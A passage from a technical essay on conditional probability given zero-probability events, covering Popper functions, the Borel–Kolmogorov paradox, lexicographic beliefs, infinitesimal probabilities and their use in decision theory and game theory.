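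Forecasters can at least find out what prior probabilities they hold. *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), the chapter that contains Jaynes's account of the telepath, borrows a method from the statistician I. J. Good that works backwards from imagined evidence to a prior. A forecaster imagines tossing a coin that keeps landing heads, and asks how many heads in a row it would take before a two-headed coin seemed as likely as a fair one. An answer of 20 implies a prior of about one in a million that the coin is two-headed, and an answer of 30 implies about one in a billion. The method measures how strongly the forecaster holds a belief, but not whether the belief is right.

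### Correct reasoning, and the question it answers

One can object that the reasoning in all of these cases is correct. A person who sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row should suspect that it isn't fair, and the same applies when the 100 heads are only supposed. If a forecaster wants to know what would probably be true in that event, the right answer is that the coin has two heads, and ignoring that possibility would be incoherent.

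The objection is right about coherence, but accuracy also depends on the weights, and reasonable people can get those wrong. When the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. Jaynes points out that they knew enough mechanics to find the idea preposterous, so they could consistently conclude that the witnesses were mistaken. The witnesses were right, and educated people, including Laplace, changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments for scientists to study.

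A forecaster who assigns accurate probabilities to the possible explanations may still answer a different question from the one intended. A teacher who asks for the chance of heads after 100 heads in a row usually wants students to see that earlier flips of a fair coin don't affect the next one. The fairness of the coin is part of the premise, even if the teacher forgot to mention it. A student who says that the coin must have two heads has reasoned well, but from a different premise. A language model may also change the premise if it interprets a very strange prompt as fiction or a simulation.

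Jaynes's version of the die problem caused a long dispute of this kind. In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, he supposed that a die had averaged 4.5 over a very large number of tosses and asked for the probability of each face on the *next* toss. He answered with the tilted distribution, which he found by maximising entropy, a measure of uncertainty. But if the die is known to be fair, the chance of a six on the next toss is 1/6. If its loading is unknown, the forecaster should assign probabilities to the possible loadings and update them on the observed average. Van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, did this starting with all loadings equally probable and obtained 0.342 for a six, close to Jaynes's 0.347.

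The two methods agree partly by luck. When the average is 3.5, Jaynes's method gives each face a probability of 1/6, while updating gives three and four 0.19 each and one and six 0.14 each. In *Updating, supposing, and maxent*, Skyrms (1987) attributes much of the controversy to confusing revising one's beliefs on evidence with supposing that the chances were different. He argues that maximising entropy is a reasonable method for supposing but not for revising beliefs.

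It is also not always desirable for a reasoner to revive a discarded hypothesis on its own. Jaynes wanted his robot to believe what people told it, because if it became sceptical in ways they could not control, it might reject a startling and important fact. He thought the people using the robot should supply the extra hypothesis when they expected to need it.

People who want an answer from the leading theory can add that theory to the premise and ask what would follow if the rolls averaged 4.5 *and* the die were fair. The loaded die then no longer affects the answer. But the longer premise is less probable. With 100 rolls and a one-in-a-million prior for the loaded die, adding that the die is fair divides the premise's probability by more than 50, and the bound on approximation error, d/P(E), grows by the same factor.

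## Popper functions: conditional probability when the condition has probability zero

When a premise E has probability zero, the bound d/P(E) and the ratio rule both fail. Written as a product, the ratio rule is

P(A and E) = P(A|E) × P(E).

If P(E) is zero, P(A and E) is zero too, and the equation P(A and E) = P(A|E) × P(E) becomes 0 = P(A|E) × 0, which is true whatever P(A|E) is. The agent's ordinary probabilities are therefore consistent with any value of P(A|E) from 0 to 1 and give no reason to prefer one over another.

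Events with probability zero arise with continuous quantities, such as the point where a dart lands, and also when an agent becomes certain of something. Someone who sees a die land on an odd number and updates by the ratio rule gives every even number probability zero from then on.

### Hájek's argument

In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, the philosopher Hájek (2003) argues that the ratio rule is a theory of a familiar notion and can therefore be wrong, since people talked about the probability of one thing given another long before anyone wrote down the rule. Most textbooks instead treat the rule as a definition, which would make it pointless to ask for a conditional probability where the ratio is undefined.

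He tests it on cases where the answer seems obvious. An infinitely fine dart lands somewhere on the line from 0 to 1, with no part favoured. Given that it landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it landed on 1/4 is surely one half, and the probability of any possible E given E is surely 1. The ratio rule gives neither answer when the condition has probability zero.

Such cases are common. Hájek proves that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots". Of the exact points where the dart could land, at most two can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and at most n can have 1/n or more. Listing these points for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on would eventually include every point with an ordinary positive probability, but no such list can include all the points on a line, so uncountably many are left over. Each of those has a probability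 of zero, no probability, or an infinitesimal probability, which is a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. If the agent's probabilities are vague, covering a range of values, then uncountably many propositions have vague probabilities as well.

Hájek relies most on cases where the condition has no probability. If he shows you a fair coin and asks for the probability of heads given that he tosses it, you can answer one half even if you assign no probability to his tossing it. He concludes that conditional probability should be the basic notion, with the ordinary probability of A defined as its probability given something certain. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* reports that this idea seems to go back at least to John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

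Easwaran accepts only part of this. Once an agent is certain that a coin landed heads, he sees no use for probabilities given tails, because the agent will never learn, test or act on tails. He would represent vague or missing probabilities by a set of precise ones, each of which gives the right answer by the ratio rule. Hájek replies that this adds something to the ratio rule and so concedes Hájek's own point. Easwaran does find the continuous case convincing. A physicist may want the distribution of a particle's energy given the exact angle at which it left the nucleus, and every exact angle has probability zero even though the particle leaves at one of them.

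### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

The natural answer was one half for Borel's random point on the equator, but similar questions about other arcs on the globe have two natural answers. Suppose someone picks a point at random from the surface of a perfectly spherical earth, with each region's probability proportional to its area. What is the probability that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator, given that it lies exactly on the half meridian that runs from pole to pole through Greenwich?

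Those latitudes take up 60 of the arc's 180 degrees, which suggests a probability of 1/3. But the belt within 30 degrees of the equator covers half of the earth's surface, so the overall probability is 1/2. Every point except the poles lies on exactly one half meridian, and nothing distinguishes one half meridian from another, so the probability should be the same on all of them. If it were 1/3 on each, the overall probability ought to be 1/3 rather than 1/2.

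Applying the ratio rule to a thin region around the arc, and then making the region thinner, can give either answer, because regions of different shapes can shrink to the same arc. A wedge between two meridians one degree apart is 111 kilometres wide at the equator and 56 kilometres wide at a latitude of 60 degrees, and it narrows to a point at the poles. Half of its area lies within 30 degrees of the equator, however thin the wedge is. A strip of constant width has about a third of its area there, and the share approaches exactly a third as the strip narrows.

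Easwaran mentions a version without geometry. Let X and Y be the errors of two independent instruments, each following the standard bell curve, and suppose that the errors are exactly equal. If we treat this as the limit of X − Y being close to 0, the probability that both errors are within half a unit of zero is 0.52. If we treat it as the limit of X/Y being close to 1, the probability is 0.22. A ratio close to 1 allows a bigger difference between the errors when they are large, so the second limit gives large errors more weight.

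Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933, concluded that one should not condition on an isolated null event at all. One conditions relative to a partition, which is a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. If the alternatives are the possible values x of a quantity X, the conditional probabilities must average back to the ordinary ones:

P(A and X lies in S) = ∫ P(A|X = x) dP(x), taken over S, for every range of values S.

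This gives 1/2 for the partition into half meridians and 1/3 for the partition into circles parallel to the great circle through Greenwich. The conditional probability of A given E thus depends on the partition to which E belongs, as well as on A and E. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) defends ordinary Bayesian practice on these grounds, since the paradox appears only when someone conditions on a null event without reference to a random variable. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Borel went further and wanted the measurement described realistically enough for its possible results to have positive probabilities.

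Averaging alone doesn't determine the value for Greenwich. Myrvold (2014) points out in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that changing the answers on any set of circles of latitude with a total probability of zero leaves every average the same. The same applies to meridian arcs, so to get 1/2 for the Greenwich arc, one must also require that neighbouring arcs have similar answers.

Easwaran defends the dependence on a partition with a puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. One prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard does. The prisoner reasons that, with two candidates left, his chance of survival has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. But if the guard chooses at random when both of the others are to die, the chance is still 1/3. The prisoner has to consider what else the guard might have said. Similarly, someone who learns that a point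 is on the Greenwich arc learns it from an instrument, and an instrument that measures longitude has different possible readings from one that measures distance from a given circle.

This is a good answer for people who learn E, but it helps less when someone only supposes E, because there may be no instrument and so nothing to single out a partition. Easwaran quotes the statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, who object even in the case of learning. They say that a statistician who hears that two quantities are equal must work out a distribution from that information alone.

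Some mathematicians have proposed general rules for choosing. Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, use only the geometry of the space. On the globe, this means measuring along the arc, which gives 1/3. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) chooses by maximising entropy, and says that any such criterion is an addition to probability theory, to be judged by how well it works as a statistical method.

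### Popper's axioms

The philosopher Karl Popper kept conditional probability as a function of A and E alone. He gave up defining it as a ratio and instead laid down rules that P(A|E) must obey for every E, null or not. Several equivalent or nearly equivalent sets of rules are in use. This one follows Bas van Fraassen's version, as Makinson presents it, with a fourth rule from Koons (2025), in *Popper Functions*:

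1. Wording makes no difference. If E and F are true in exactly the same states, then P(A|E) = P(A|F) for every A.
2. For each E, P(E|E) = 1, and one of two things holds. Either the numbers P(A|E) obey the ordinary laws of probability, or P(A|E) = 1 for every A whatsoever.
3. P(A and B|E) = P(A|E) × P(B|A and E).
4. For at least one choice of A and E, P(A|E) is not 1.

Van Fraassen calls a condition *normal* if it yields ordinary probabilities and *abnormal* if it gives everything a probability of 1. The ordinary probability of A is P(A|Ω), where Ω is certain to occur. With Ω in place of E, rule 3 becomes P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), so the ratio rule still holds wherever P(A) is above zero. Rule 3 also applies when E is a null event, and it then relates probabilities given one null event to probabilities given others.

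*Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) explains that these rules cover more conditions than classical probability but do not require countable additivity, the principle that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Dropping this requirement allows a Popper function to exist for any set of states, finite or infinite.

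### A box that is certainly empty

Suppose a forecaster is certain that a sealed box is empty. The only alternatives are that it contains a coin or a key, and both have probability zero. The forecaster says that if the box isn't empty, a key is three times as likely as a coin. The ratio rule can't produce this answer because it would have to divide zero by zero, but a single Popper function can represent it together with all the forecaster's other probabilities.

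| Condition | Empty (a) | Coin (b) | Key (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a or b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a or c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b or c | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rule 3 requires that P(a) = P(a or b) × P(a|a or b). The forecaster is certain of a, so P(a) and P(a or b) are both 1, and P(a|a or b) must also be 1. This determines the row for "a or b". For the key, the same rule gives P(c) = P(b or c) × P(c|b or c), or 0 = 0 × 3/4. This equation would hold with any other number in place of 3/4, so the forecaster has to supply that number separately.

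The table has a simple structure. The top layer puts all the probability on an empty box, and a second layer puts 1/4 on a coin and 3/4 on a key. To answer a question about some premise, the forecaster goes down to the first layer that gives the premise a positive probability and applies the ratio rule there. Easwaran reports that John Kemeny proved in 1955 that with finitely many states every Popper function works like this, with each state having positive probability in at most one layer. (The next section deals with such lists of distributions, and with infinitesimals, which serve much the same purpose.)

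Coherence still limits which conditional probabilities a forecaster can assign inside the second layer. Suppose the box might also contain a ring, and the forecaster thinks a ring and a key are equally likely if it contains one of the two. Since a key is three times as likely as a coin, a ring must be too. The forecaster would be incoherent if they also said that a coin and a ring were equally likely given that the box held one of them, even though every event involved has probability zero.

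Now suppose that the second layer puts all its probability on the coin. A third layer could put all its probability on the key, and the forecaster could then still reason about the key as a remote possibility. If no layer includes the key, it is an abnormal condition. Given that the box contains a key, the probability that it contains a coin is then 1, and so is the probability that it doesn't. The forecaster is treating a key in the box like a contradiction, and these probabilities are useless as predictions.

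Makinson compares several systems by how they treat conditions that are consistent but have probability zero. Popper's rules allow each such condition to be normal or abnormal, while Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's system makes them all normal. Rudolf Carnap's system avoids the problem by giving probability zero only to contradictions, but a single update by the ratio rule can break this restriction. For example, updating on the die having landed on an odd number gives probability zero to its having landed on an even number, which is not a contradiction.

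Conditioning a Popper function also gives an agent no way to retract something already learned. Suppose a friend shakes the box and reports that it isn't empty. The forecaster accepts this and moves to the second layer. Later the friend admits to having shaken the wrong box and reports that the right one is empty. Conditioning on both reports means conditioning on "not empty and empty", which gives everything a probability of 1. The forecaster has to undo the first update and start again from the original function, which Easwaran regards as a different process from conditioning. An agent can use a Popper function to condition on a surprising truth, but one who might be told something false needs to assign probabilities to the reports as well as to the contents of the box.

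### How little the ordinary probabilities determine

The forecaster's 3/4 was a free choice, and so are probabilities given null conditions in general. In *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, Pruss (2015) takes two Popper functions, P and Q, defined for the same events. He builds a third that uses P's values for every condition with positive probability under P, and Q's values for every condition that is null under P. The result, which he calls a "frankenfunction", is also a Popper function.

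Rule 3 is the only one that such a swap could break, and it still holds in every case. If E is null, so is "A and E", and all three numbers in the rule come from Q. If neither is null, all three come from P. If E has positive probability but "A and E" is null, then P(A|E) and P(A and B|E) are both zero, so the equation holds whatever number comes from Q.

A coherent agent could therefore have excellent beliefs about everything that has a positive probability and absurd beliefs about everything else. Even if every ordinary probability is correct, so that d is exactly zero, the agent's answer to a question about a condition with probability zero may be as wrong as possible.

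### Symmetry as a guide

When ordinary probabilities can't settle the matter, symmetry might, and it works well for a fair spinner that can stop at any angle. In *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities*, Pruss notes that some Popper functions for the spinner give the same answers however one rotates it. There are 72 angles that are multiples of five degrees and 45 that are multiples of eight, including 9 that are both. Given that the spinner stops at one of these 108 angles, the probability is 72/108 for a multiple of five and 45/108 for a multiple of eight. The first is 1.6 times the second, as one would expect, but ordinary probability gives zero for both.

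The same paper shows that such comparisons have limits. A natural rule is that A is at least as likely as B if P(A|A or B) is at least as high as P(B|A or B). By that rule, "empty" and "empty or a key" are equally likely in the box example, because both have a probability of 1 given that one of them is true. Equally likely events should have equally likely opposites, but the rule makes the opposite of the first, "a coin or a key", more likely than the opposite of the second, "a coin". Pruss proves that no suitably general definition based on conditional probabilities and the logical relations between events always satisfies the standard axioms for comparing probabilities.

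With a dartboard, requiring symmetry can make a Popper function useless when the condition is a finite set of points. Pruss (2013), in *Problems for isometrically invariant Popper functions in the plane*, requires that P(A|E) stay the same when one shifts, rotates or reflects A and E together. If the region contains a solid disc, and the function is defined for at least all the countable sets of points in the region, then every finite set of points is abnormal. Given that the dart landed on one of two marked points, such a function assigns probability 1 to each point, and also to the dart having landed on neither.

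The proof uses a paradoxical set, which is roughly a set of points that one can divide into two parts and then cut up and move each part to make the whole set again. A symmetric function has no sensible way to share out probability between parts that each match the whole, and some countable set ends up abnormal. Any part of an abnormal set is abnormal too, so at least one single point is, and by symmetry every other point is as well. Finally, finitely many abnormal sets together make another abnormal set. Pruss thinks that functions which only have to survive shifts avoid this result in any number of dimensions, and he blames the rotations that become available in two. (Rotating a spinner only slides points along a circle.)

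On the globe, rotational symmetry supports an answer of 1/3 for the Greenwich arc and for every other half meridian. But a forecaster who answers 1/3 can be made to lose money. Before learning the longitude, the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator, and so pays 50p for a bet that returns £1 if it is. Someone then announces the longitude. Whatever it is, the forecaster now values the bet at about 33p, sells it at that price and loses 17p. The forecaster has violated conglomerability, the principle that an overall probability should lie between the lowest and highest of the conditional probabilities across a partition. Easwaran explains that, for continuous quantities, a conditional probability that depends only on A and E must violate this principle for some partition. This is his main reason for preferring Kolmogorov's approach.

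### Myrvold's case against

Myrvold concludes that probabilities given null events are, for the most part, "more trouble than they are worth". He argues that even Hájek's dart is less simple than it looks. Let X be the dart's position and Y its square root. Asking whether X is 1/4 or 3/4, given that it is one of the two, is the same as asking whether Y is 0.5 or about 0.87. X is spread evenly, which suggests a probability of 0.5 for the lower value. But Y's values are denser towards 1, and about 1.73 times as dense at 0.87 as at 0.5, which suggests a probability of 0.37 instead.

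People who want to keep the answer of one half can avoid contradicting themselves only by treating all the points in any finite set as equally likely, however the values are distributed. The drawback is that they must then treat 0.5 and 0.9 as equally likely, given that the value is one of the two, even for a quantity that is almost always very close to 0.5.

He also discusses the Eternal Coin, an example from the philosopher Cian Dorr. A fair coin is tossed every day, through an infinite past and future, and each toss is independent of the rest. Suppose it has landed heads on every past day. The probability of heads today should still be one half. But we should also treat today and tomorrow alike, since nothing distinguishes them, and these two requirements conflict.

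To see why, suppose that the coin landed heads on every past day or will land heads on every future day. Given this, let p be the probability that it landed heads on every past day and f the probability that it will on every future day, both above zero. Let h be the probability of heads today given the first possibility, and k the probability given the second. The odds between "heads every day before today" and "heads today and every day after" are p to kf. Move everything forward by one day, and the odds between "heads every day before tomorrow" and "heads tomorrow and every day after" are hp to f. If today is not special, the two odds are equal, so p/(kf) = hp/f, and hk = 1. Neither h nor k can exceed 1, so both must equal 1, which means that a fair coin that has always landed heads is certain to land heads today.

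Dorr accepts this conclusion and gives up independence. Myrvold would rather leave such conditional probabilities undefined, so he can keep both requirements for every condition with a positive probability.

Myrvold argues that science would lose little. Statisticians use the probability of some data given an exact value of an unknown quantity. In an example adapted from Thomas Bayes, someone throws a ball at random onto a square table with sides of length 1, and it stops at a distance x from the left side. A second ball then has a probability x of stopping to the left of the first. The first ball's exact position has probability zero, but one can describe the whole process without conditioning on it, by giving a probability for every *range* of positions together with each result for the second ball. All the usual inferences follow. Real instruments also have finitely many distinguishable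 readings, so what a scientist learns from them has a positive probability. He adds that where the set-up singles out one partition, as it does here, talk of probabilities given exact values is harmless.

Hájek had anticipated the objection that people disagree about the numbers. He replies that if such a case has any answer, the ratio rule is inadequate, whichever answer is right. Some answers seem beyond dispute. Given that the dart landed exactly on 1/4, the probability that it landed on 1/4 is 1, and the probability that an unrelated fair coin lands heads is still 1/2. Someone who follows Myrvold's advice has to leave even these probabilities undefined. In practice that may not matter much, because conditioning on a narrow range around 1/4 gives almost the same results.

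This approach is harder to apply to the sealed box, because no slightly wider premise with positive probability can stand in for "the box isn't empty". The forecaster must either be less than certain that the box is empty or supply a second layer. The same difficulty can arise with choices, since game theorists, as Easwaran notes, sometimes need probabilities conditional on actions that a rational player would never take. The problems with the paradoxical sets and the Eternal Coin don't arise here, because they require infinitely many possibilities. With finitely many, any second layer gives a coherent Popper function.

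That freedom is also the approach's weakness. A locksmith and a coin dealer might both be certain that the box is empty. But the locksmith thinks that if it isn't, a key is three times as likely as a coin, and the dealer thinks the reverse. Both are coherent, and they agree about everything to which either gives a positive probability. Opening the box and finding it empty, as both expect, would not show whose odds were better.

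## Lexicographic beliefs and infinitesimal probabilities

The locksmith and the coin dealer used their second layer of belief only to answer questions, but economists use the same kind of structure to explain choices. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) defines a lexicographic probability system as an ordered list of probability distributions p₁, p₂ and so on over the same states. To choose between two acts, the agent compares their expected utilities under p₁. If those are equal, the agent compares them under p₂, then under p₃ if they are still equal, and so on, much as words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match.

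Suppose an operator is certain that a machine and the sensor monitoring it both work, so p₁ puts all its probability on that case. If exactly one has failed, the operator thinks a sensor failure is nine times as likely as a machine failure, so p₂ puts 0.9 on the sensor alone failing and 0.1 on the machine alone failing. A double failure seems even more remote, so it is left to p₃, which puts all its probability on it.

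An insurer now offers to cover any losses. The table shows what the operator would gain or lose, in pounds, with no cover, with free cover and with cover that costs a penny.

| Choice | Both work | Only the sensor fails | Only the machine fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 0 | −100 | −10,000 | −50,000,000 |
| Free cover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover for a penny | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

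Free cover weakly dominates no cover, meaning it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. But an agent who has only p₁ expects to lose nothing either way, so might turn the free cover down. With the full list, the operator takes the free cover, because the two choices tie under p₁ and having no cover loses £1,090 on average under p₂.

Blume and colleagues wanted to rule out weakly dominated choices and to supply the conditional beliefs that expected utility theory lacks when a premise has probability zero. Both problems arise because the theory treats all acts as equally good given an event that the agent is certain won't happen. *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond, 1992) illustrates this with a single agent who receives a payoff of 1 with probability one, and with probability zero gets to choose between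 payoffs of 2 and 0. A plan to choose 0 has the same expected payoff as a plan to choose 2, although nobody who actually faced the choice would take 0.

One remedy would be to give every state a positive ordinary probability. Blume and colleagues consider this too restrictive, partly because game theorists need to describe players who are certain what their opponents will do. They instead weaken an assumption of expected utility theory called the Archimedean axiom. It states that if x is better than y, and y is better than z, then some lottery between x and z is still better than y, provided that the chance of z is small enough. (Another lottery, with a large enough chance of z, must be worse than y.)

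The operator violates this axiom. The operator prefers free cover to no cover, and no cover to cover that costs a penny. But any lottery between free cover and cover that costs a penny is worse for the operator than no cover, however small the chance of paying, because the lottery has a negative expected value under p₁. Blume and colleagues therefore require the axiom only for acts that differ in a single state.

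Their example is a die that may land on a face, on an edge or, even less probably, on a corner. One bet pays $v if the die lands on the face marked 1. Another pays $1 if it lands on the face marked 2 or on any edge. The first bet is better if v is greater than 1 and the second is better otherwise, so no value of v makes them equally good.

### Conditioning the list

To condition the list on a premise E, the agent drops every distribution that gives E a probability of zero and applies the ratio rule to each of the others, keeping them in order. If every state has a positive probability in at least one distribution, this works for every possible premise, and Blume and colleagues prove that the new list represents the agent's preferences given E.

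| Premise | Distributions kept | First belief | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor has failed | p₂ and p₃ | Only the sensor has failed | Both have failed |
| Something has failed | p₂ and p₃ | Sensor alone 0.9, machine alone 0.1 | Both have failed |
| Both work or both have failed | p₁ and p₃ | Both work | Both have failed |
| Both have failed | p₃ | Both have failed | None |

An operator with lexicographic beliefs who learned that the sensor had failed would be certain that the machine still worked, but would accept free insurance on it because fallback beliefs break the tie. A Popper function would give the same first beliefs, but it has no fallbacks to break ties.

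That certainty comes entirely from placing a double failure on its own level. If a power surge could destroy both devices at once, a double failure might belong in p₂ with the single failures. Suppose p₂ assigned probability 0.8 to the sensor failing alone, 0.1 to the machine failing alone and 0.1 to both failing. The probability that the machine still works, given that the sensor has failed, would then be 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

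### Infinitesimal probabilities

A single distribution can represent the same beliefs if some of its probabilities are infinitesimal. Let ε be a positive infinitesimal. Its square, ε², is also positive but infinitely small compared with ε. The combined distribution is (1 − ε − ε²)p₁ + εp₂ + ε²p₃. It assigns probability 1 − ε − ε² to both devices working, 0.9ε to a failure of the sensor alone, 0.1ε to a failure of the machine alone, and ε² to a double failure.

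No possible state has a probability of zero any more, so the ratio rule always works. For instance,

P(both have failed | the sensor has failed) = ε² / (0.9ε + ε²) = ε / (0.9 + ε).

This is infinitesimal, so the nearest ordinary number is 0. Given that something has failed, the probability that only the sensor has failed is 0.9ε / (ε + ε²) = 0.9 / (1 + ε), and the nearest ordinary number is 0.9. Both 0 and 0.9 agree with the list.

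Infinitesimals can also express distinctions that the list leaves out. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, includes an example that fits two devices which each fail with probability ε. Their failures are independent if the probability that both fail is ε², but not if it is ε³. Yet the two distributions correspond to the same list and lead to the same choice between any two bets with ordinary payoffs.

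The same holds if both devices fail with probability 1,000ε², a thousand times the figure for independent failures. That difference could matter a great deal to a safety engineer, but a list can show only that a double failure is infinitely less likely than a single one, not how strongly the failures are correlated.

### When the representations agree

Halpern shows when lists, Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities are interchangeable. With finitely many states, Popper functions correspond one to one with lists whose levels do not overlap, such as the operator's. Every list, even one whose levels overlap, also has an infinitesimal counterpart that leads to the same choices, and any infinitesimal can be used to build it.

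Lists with overlapping levels can represent preferences that Popper functions cannot. Suppose the first level gives states A and B probability 1/2 each, and the second level gives A probability 1. The agent would rather have £1 if A occurs than £1 if B occurs, but would switch to the bet on B if its prize were anything above £1. Infinitesimals can represent this by giving A probability 1/2 + ε and B probability 1/2 − ε. A Popper function uses only ordinary numbers, so it has to give both states 1/2, which would make the agent indifferent between the two £1 bets.

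With infinitely many states, whether Popper functions correspond to lists depends on countable additivity. If everything is countably additive, they still do, as Wolfgang Spohn proved in 1986, though the lists may be infinitely long. Otherwise, the correspondence can fail. Halpern credits the philosopher Robert Stalnaker with an example in which someone picks a natural number at random, with none favoured. A Popper function can make all the members of any finite set equally likely, given that the number is in that set. For a list to do the same, one of its distributions would have to give every number the same positive probability. This is impossible, because any positive probability is more than 1/N for some whole number N, and any N numbers would then have a total probability above 1.

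Infinitesimals avoid this problem by giving each number probability ε, so a set of five numbers has probability 5ε. Halpern shows that with infinitely many states, infinitesimal probabilities are more general than lists, even if we require a form of countable additivity.

In *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, Hazel Brickhill and Leon Horsten connect the three approaches named in the title using one particular theory of infinitesimal probability. In that theory, an event's probability is a kind of limit of its share of finite samples of states as the samples grow. They prove that every Popper function has a counterpart in this theory that differs from it only by infinitesimals and gives probability zero only to the impossible event. The converse also holds. They also prove that one can compare the theory's probabilities lexicographically, level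 by level.

The first proof has to change the set of states. In this theory, the ratio between the probabilities of any two single states is an ordinary positive number, so no state can be infinitely less likely than another. Brickhill and Horsten therefore replace each state with infinitely many points and use only samples in which the more probable levels have far more points. In the operator's case, a sample with ten points for a double failure would need more than 100 for each single failure and more than 10,000 for both devices working. As the samples grow, the ratios between levels increase without limit.

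Brickhill and Horsten present their results as reassurance for people who trust one of the three theories but doubt another. Someone who finds Popper's axioms obscure but accepts infinitesimals now has a reason to accept both. This reassurance is about coherence. Rewriting the operator's beliefs in terms of ε does not show that the sensor really is nine times as likely to fail as the machine.

Halpern is also wary of calling the theories equivalent. The philosopher Vann McGee proved an earlier version of the first theorem and concluded that Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities "amount to the same thing". Halpern replies that two probabilities can agree up to an infinitesimal, as 1/2 + ε and 1/2 do, and still lead to different choices.

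### Ruling nothing out while expecting a rational opponent

Lexicographic beliefs resolve a puzzle about games that Larry Samuelson raised in 1992. In *Admissibility in Games*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) present it with two players, Ann, who chooses Up or Down, and Bob, who chooses Left or Right. For Bob, Left weakly dominates Right. Ann does better with Up if Bob plays Left, and with Down if he plays Right.

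If rationality includes avoiding weakly dominated choices, a rational Bob plays Left. If Ann thinks Bob is rational, she should therefore give Left a probability of 1. But the usual reason for avoiding weakly dominated choices is that a careful player rules nothing out, so Ann should also give Right a positive probability. No single ordinary distribution can do both. With a list, Ann can put Left on the first level and Right on the second. She then plays Up without treating Right as impossible.

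Brandenburger and colleagues say that Ann *assumes* an event if she considers it infinitely more likely than its opposite. With finitely many states, this means that every state in which the event happens comes earlier in her list than every state in which it doesn't. Assuming differs from ordinary belief in that someone can assume an event without assuming a weaker one. The operator assumes that both devices work, but does not assume that either both work or only the sensor has failed. This is because a failure of the sensor alone is only nine times as likely as a failure of the machine alone.

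In another of their games, Ann has a third option, Middle, which is never a rational choice. Bob is sure she will play Up, in which case his two actions give him the same payoff. If he considers Middle infinitely more likely than Down, he plays Left, and if he considers Down infinitely more likely than Middle, he plays Right. His action therefore depends on which of two moves he considers more likely, even though he expects her to make neither.

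Assuming that Ann is rational can determine how Bob ranks Down and Middle. If Bob allows that Ann might have beliefs that make Down rational, he must rank it above Middle, which no beliefs make rational, and so he plays Right. Ann would then presumably play Down, not Up as Bob originally expected. In this game, the players' beliefs about remote possibilities affect both what they do and what they should initially expect.

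The general theorem concerns models that include every possible belief about the other player. Suppose both players are rational, assume that the other is rational, assume that the other is rational and assumes this of them, and so on for m steps. They can then play exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. If the model also satisfies a continuity condition, the players cannot meet these requirements for every m, except in trivial games. Each step requires Ann to place a smaller set of possibilities above all the others, and she eventually runs out of levels because her list has only finitely many.

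Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, show that unlimited reasoning of this kind is possible if one gives up continuity. The players then choose exactly the strategies that survive every round of deletion. But their model depends on the game, and they leave open whether a single model could work for all games with the same strategies. Barelli and Galanis (2010), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, use ordinary probabilities instead of lists.

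### Choosing a fallback in advance

Halpern suggests thinking of the levels as an agent's hypotheses about how the world works. The agent uses the first hypothesis until something happens that had zero probability under it, and then turns to the second. This could make predictions more reliable, because the agent has to decide in advance what it would believe if its first hypothesis failed. Other people can then examine the fallback before they rely on it.

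Hammond points out that players in a game cannot wait until a theory fails to work out a new one, because one player's choice now may depend on what another would do after a move that nobody expects. He had once argued that a lone decision-maker can ignore branches of probability zero until one of them occurs. Waiting does not help a planner either, because a planner needs the answer before the event.

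An agent turns to a fallback theory of this kind only after observing something its first theory rules out, so an agent that is too sure of its first theory may use a good second theory too late or never. Suppose the first theory is that a coin is fair and the second is that it has two heads. After 100 heads in a row, the agent still thinks the coin is fair and gives the next head a probability of 1/2, because a fair coin has a positive probability of producing that run. Jaynes's dead hypotheses had small but ordinary probabilities, so enough evidence could revive them, but no finite run of heads can revive a hypothesis that starts out infinitely less likely.

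Choices reveal only part of the lower levels. Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences determine p₁ uniquely, but determine the later distributions only up to mixing with earlier ones. For example, replacing the operator's p₂ with an equal mixture of p₁ and p₂ would change no choices. Forbidding the levels to overlap removes this ambiguity. Brandenburger and colleagues impose a restriction of this kind, but *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption* (2016) objects that it has no compelling behavioral rationale. Lee (2012), in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*, argues that the lower levels are less convincing as beliefs given null events when many lists represent the same preferences, which happens when the states include another agent's lexicographic beliefs.

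Even a complete record of the operator's choices would show only what the operator believes. Testing whether the 0.9 is accurate would require observing many failures, and someone who had observed them would hardly be certain that both devices worked.

### One in a billion is not infinitesimal

The operator's certainty is also unrealistic, because real machines and sensors fail with some ordinary probability. In Hammond's version of the Archimedean axiom for numbers, for any positive q, some whole number n makes nq greater than 1. For example, if q is one in a billion, n can be a billion and one. No whole number is large enough when q is infinitesimal.

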